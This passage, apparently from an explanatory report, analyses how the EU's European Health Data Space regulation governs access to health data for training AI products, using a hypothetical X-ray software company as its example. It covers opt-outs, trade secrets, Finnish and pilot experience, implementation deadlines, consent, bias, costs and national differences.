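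Finally, a member state can pass a law that gives access to the data of people who have opted out. Access is allowed for public health protection, policymaking, official statistics and research that serves an important public interest, but only if the applicant cannot get the data in time by other means. The applicant must be a public body with health tasks, or an organisation that carries out such tasks or works for a public authority. The X-ray company could not use this exception for its ordinary product development, but might qualify if a health ministry commissioned it to study a new lung disease.

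### Trade secrets

Hospitals and companies cannot refuse to share data merely because the data contain trade secrets or are protected by intellectual property law. They must identify the sensitive parts and explain why these need protection. The access body then decides how to protect them, for example by removing some information, requiring a contract or configuring the secure environment so that users cannot see certain details. If a serious risk remains, it must refuse access to the data concerned.

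This affects the X-ray company in both roles, because developers of healthcare products are also data holders, unless they are very small. From 2031 it must make data from its completed clinical studies available. A competitor could then apply to use these data to train its own model. The company could object that the data reveal how its software works, but the access body would decide whether they do.

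The labels that the company's radiologists add to hospital images could also benefit others. According to the regulation's recitals, users should return improved datasets to the original holder free of charge, though member states set the detailed rules.

### Data protection law and the AI Act

Data protection law still applies throughout, and each party needs a legal basis for its part of the work. The hospital relies on its new legal duty to share data, and the access body relies on its public task. The X-ray company must show its own basis, probably its legitimate interest in developing a product. The proposed data omnibus would confirm that legitimate interest can be a basis for training AI.

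Responsibility for the data also changes at each stage. The hospital is responsible for handing over the images, the access body for preparing them, and the company for what it does with them in the secure environment.

The Commission must take Article 10 of the AI Act into account when it specifies the quality label. A label could give the company much of the information it needs for its technical file, including where the images came from and which patients are missing. But the company must still check that the images suit its product.

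Both laws can also apply to the finished software. If the company claims that its product works with electronic health record systems, the product must meet the EHDS requirements for exchanging data with them, as well as the requirements of device law and the AI Act.

### Evidence from Finland and the pilot

Finland set up a central permit authority, Findata, under a 2019 law, and it began taking applications in 2020. Findata combines data from several holders and gives researchers access in a secure environment, much as the EHDS will. In its early years it charged €1,000 for a permit decision and €115 an hour to prepare the data, so a dataset that took 100 hours would have cost €12,500, plus any charge for the secure environment.

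Finnish researchers complained about delays and costs, particularly after May 2022, when secure environments first had to pass an audit. Some of the delays were probably start-up problems, but the Finnish experience is still a warning for the EHDS, because Finland had good national registers and a single permit authority, and a country with neither may take longer.

The EU tested cooperation between countries in the HealthData@EU Pilot. The European Public Health Association's *HealthData@EU Pilot* describes it as a two-year project that began in October 2022 with 17 partners, but HealthData@EU Pilot (2025) gives its duration as 27 months. According to the Danish Health Data Authority's *The use of health data for secondary purposes*, researchers could search the partners' catalogues together, apply with a single form and, if necessary, bring data to one place.

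The HealthData@EU Pilot tested the network in five studies, described in its *Deliverable 9.1 Use cases report* (2025). National access rules varied, and differing standards for describing and coding data made the data harder to combine. The pilot shows that the network can be built, but because it covered only five studies run by willing partners, it provides little evidence of how access bodies will handle hundreds of applications or a hospital that does not want to take part.

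Forster et al. (2025) used logs, questionnaires and interviews to follow researchers who sought health data in four European countries before the EHDS. The researchers found poor descriptions in national catalogues, and approval times were inconsistent because national rules differed. The study covers only a few projects, so it cannot establish a typical waiting time. The pilot revealed the same two problems, which the EHDS addresses with standard descriptions and common deadlines.

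The access bodies will provide better figures. Every two years, they must report how many permits they issued and refused, how long applicants waited for data, and how many AI products were developed using that data. The first reports covering the new system should appear in about 2031.

### Preparation in late 2026

Member states must name their access bodies by 26 March 2027, which is less than four months away as of early December 2026. The Commission must adopt many of the detailed rules by the same date, including those on secure environments, application forms and the quality label.

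Many of the implementing acts still have to be written. Komulainen (2026), in *EHDS-asetukseen liittyvä komiteatyö*, counts 28 in total and reports a plan to deal with 18 of them by the March deadline. Komulainen, who represents Finland on the committee that votes on the acts, notes that the drafts the committee discusses are not public and that outside experts may have very little time to comment.

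In April 2026, the European Commission published rules for the EHDS Board, in which member states will coordinate their work. The Board is to cooperate with the AI Board, and their cooperation could help align the quality label with Article 10. TEHDAS2, a project of national bodies, has produced *Draft technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments*, but its documents do not bind the Commission.

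Other rules were still drafts in the autumn. The Commission published its proposal for the technical network between countries on 1 September and took comments until 29 September, according to Europalov's entry in a Norwegian database of EU law, *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026). If the rules on secure environments are late, access bodies will have less than two years to buy and test systems powerful enough to train a modern image model.

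### Consent and public trust

The Commission's original proposal of 2022 gave patients no right to opt out of secondary use of their data. Privacy groups wanted such use to require the patient's consent. The opt-out is a compromise between the two positions.

Supporters of consent argue that patients tell doctors intimate things to be treated, not to help a company develop a product. Many will never hear about the opt-out, so their silence does not mean they agree. Replacing names with codes offers limited protection, because an unusual illness combined with an age and a town may identify someone.

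The case against requiring consent for secondary use of health data is that hospitals would have to contact millions of patients, many of whom would not answer even if they had no objection. The European Parliament and Council therefore decided that member states may no longer require consent for such use under the EHDS. Member states can still impose stricter safeguards for genetic and other molecular data, and for data from wellness apps and biobanks.

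An opt-out works only if people trust the system enough that few of them leave it. In 2021, England set out to collect records from family doctors for research and planning. More than a million people opted out within about a month, and the government postponed the scheme. Experts quoted in Gesund.at's *EHDS* (2026) consider a visible practical benefit decisive for public acceptance. Patients may see the benefits of primary use fairly soon, when a doctor abroad can read their prescriptions, but better AI will take years.

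### Bias caused by opt-outs

Opt-outs can also make the data less representative. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 patients belong to a minority, and 20% of the minority patients opt out, compared with 5% of the others. The minority's share of the data falls from 10% to 8.6%. The X-ray company can correct for this by giving the remaining minority patients more weight in training.

The company cannot correct so easily for differences within a group. People with HIV, for example, may opt out more often because they fear discrimination. Some of them develop an infection that can cause a collapsed lung, so the software's data would include too few such cases, and the company might not know they were missing.

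This justifies measuring the effect, but it is a weak reason to abolish the opt-out. A system based on consent would probably leave out more people, and a system with no choice could lead patients to withhold information from their doctors, which would harm both the data and their care. By March 2033, the Commission must examine how opt-outs affect research. Until then, access bodies could publish the opt-out rate by age and region, so that developers at least know where to look for gaps.

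### Costs for hospitals and profits for companies

Hospitals have to describe their datasets, keep the descriptions up to date and deliver data on time. An access body can impose a daily penalty on a data holder that misses the deadline, and member states decide how far public hospitals can also be fined. The fees can cover the work of preparing data for a particular user, but may not cover the cost of describing datasets that nobody requests. To do this work, a small hospital may have to take staff away from systems that doctors use every day.

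The law eases the burden on some data holders. Member states can let a specialised organisation take over the duties of certain holders, and access bodies must support small holders such as medical practices and pharmacies. Hospitals may also gain from corrected data and better diagnostic software, but they bear the costs before any benefits arrive, and the hospital that supplies the images may not benefit.

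Companies, by contrast, pay only for access and keep the profits from their products. The European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies' *The European Health Data Space moves European competitiveness from myth to market* makes the economic case for giving companies access, arguing that the EHDS could give Europe a trusted and competitive basis for innovation in healthcare and AI. Public researchers rarely turn a model into a certified product, so patients would benefit less if companies had no access.

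The regulation's recitals state that the research should lead to products at "affordable and fair prices", but no article enforces this. A health service could therefore supply images for only the cost of preparing them and later pay a high price for the resulting software. The duties to publish results and to share companies' own study data give the public something in return. Health services could obtain more by negotiating as large buyers, particularly if they cooperate.

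### Differences between member states

Even with common deadlines, the X-ray company will face national differences. Member states decide whether an ethics committee must review the application, whether to allow exceptions to the opt-out and which users pay reduced fees. Defenders of this freedom point out that attitudes to health data vary, and that a country where patients distrust the system may need stricter safeguards to keep them from opting out.

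A project that needs data from all five countries must wait for the slowest access body. If each body has an 80% chance of deciding within three months, and the decisions are independent, the chance that all five do so is only about 33%. Mutual recognition would help most, because a body that trusted another's assessment could limit its own review to questions specific to its country, such as the national ethics rules.
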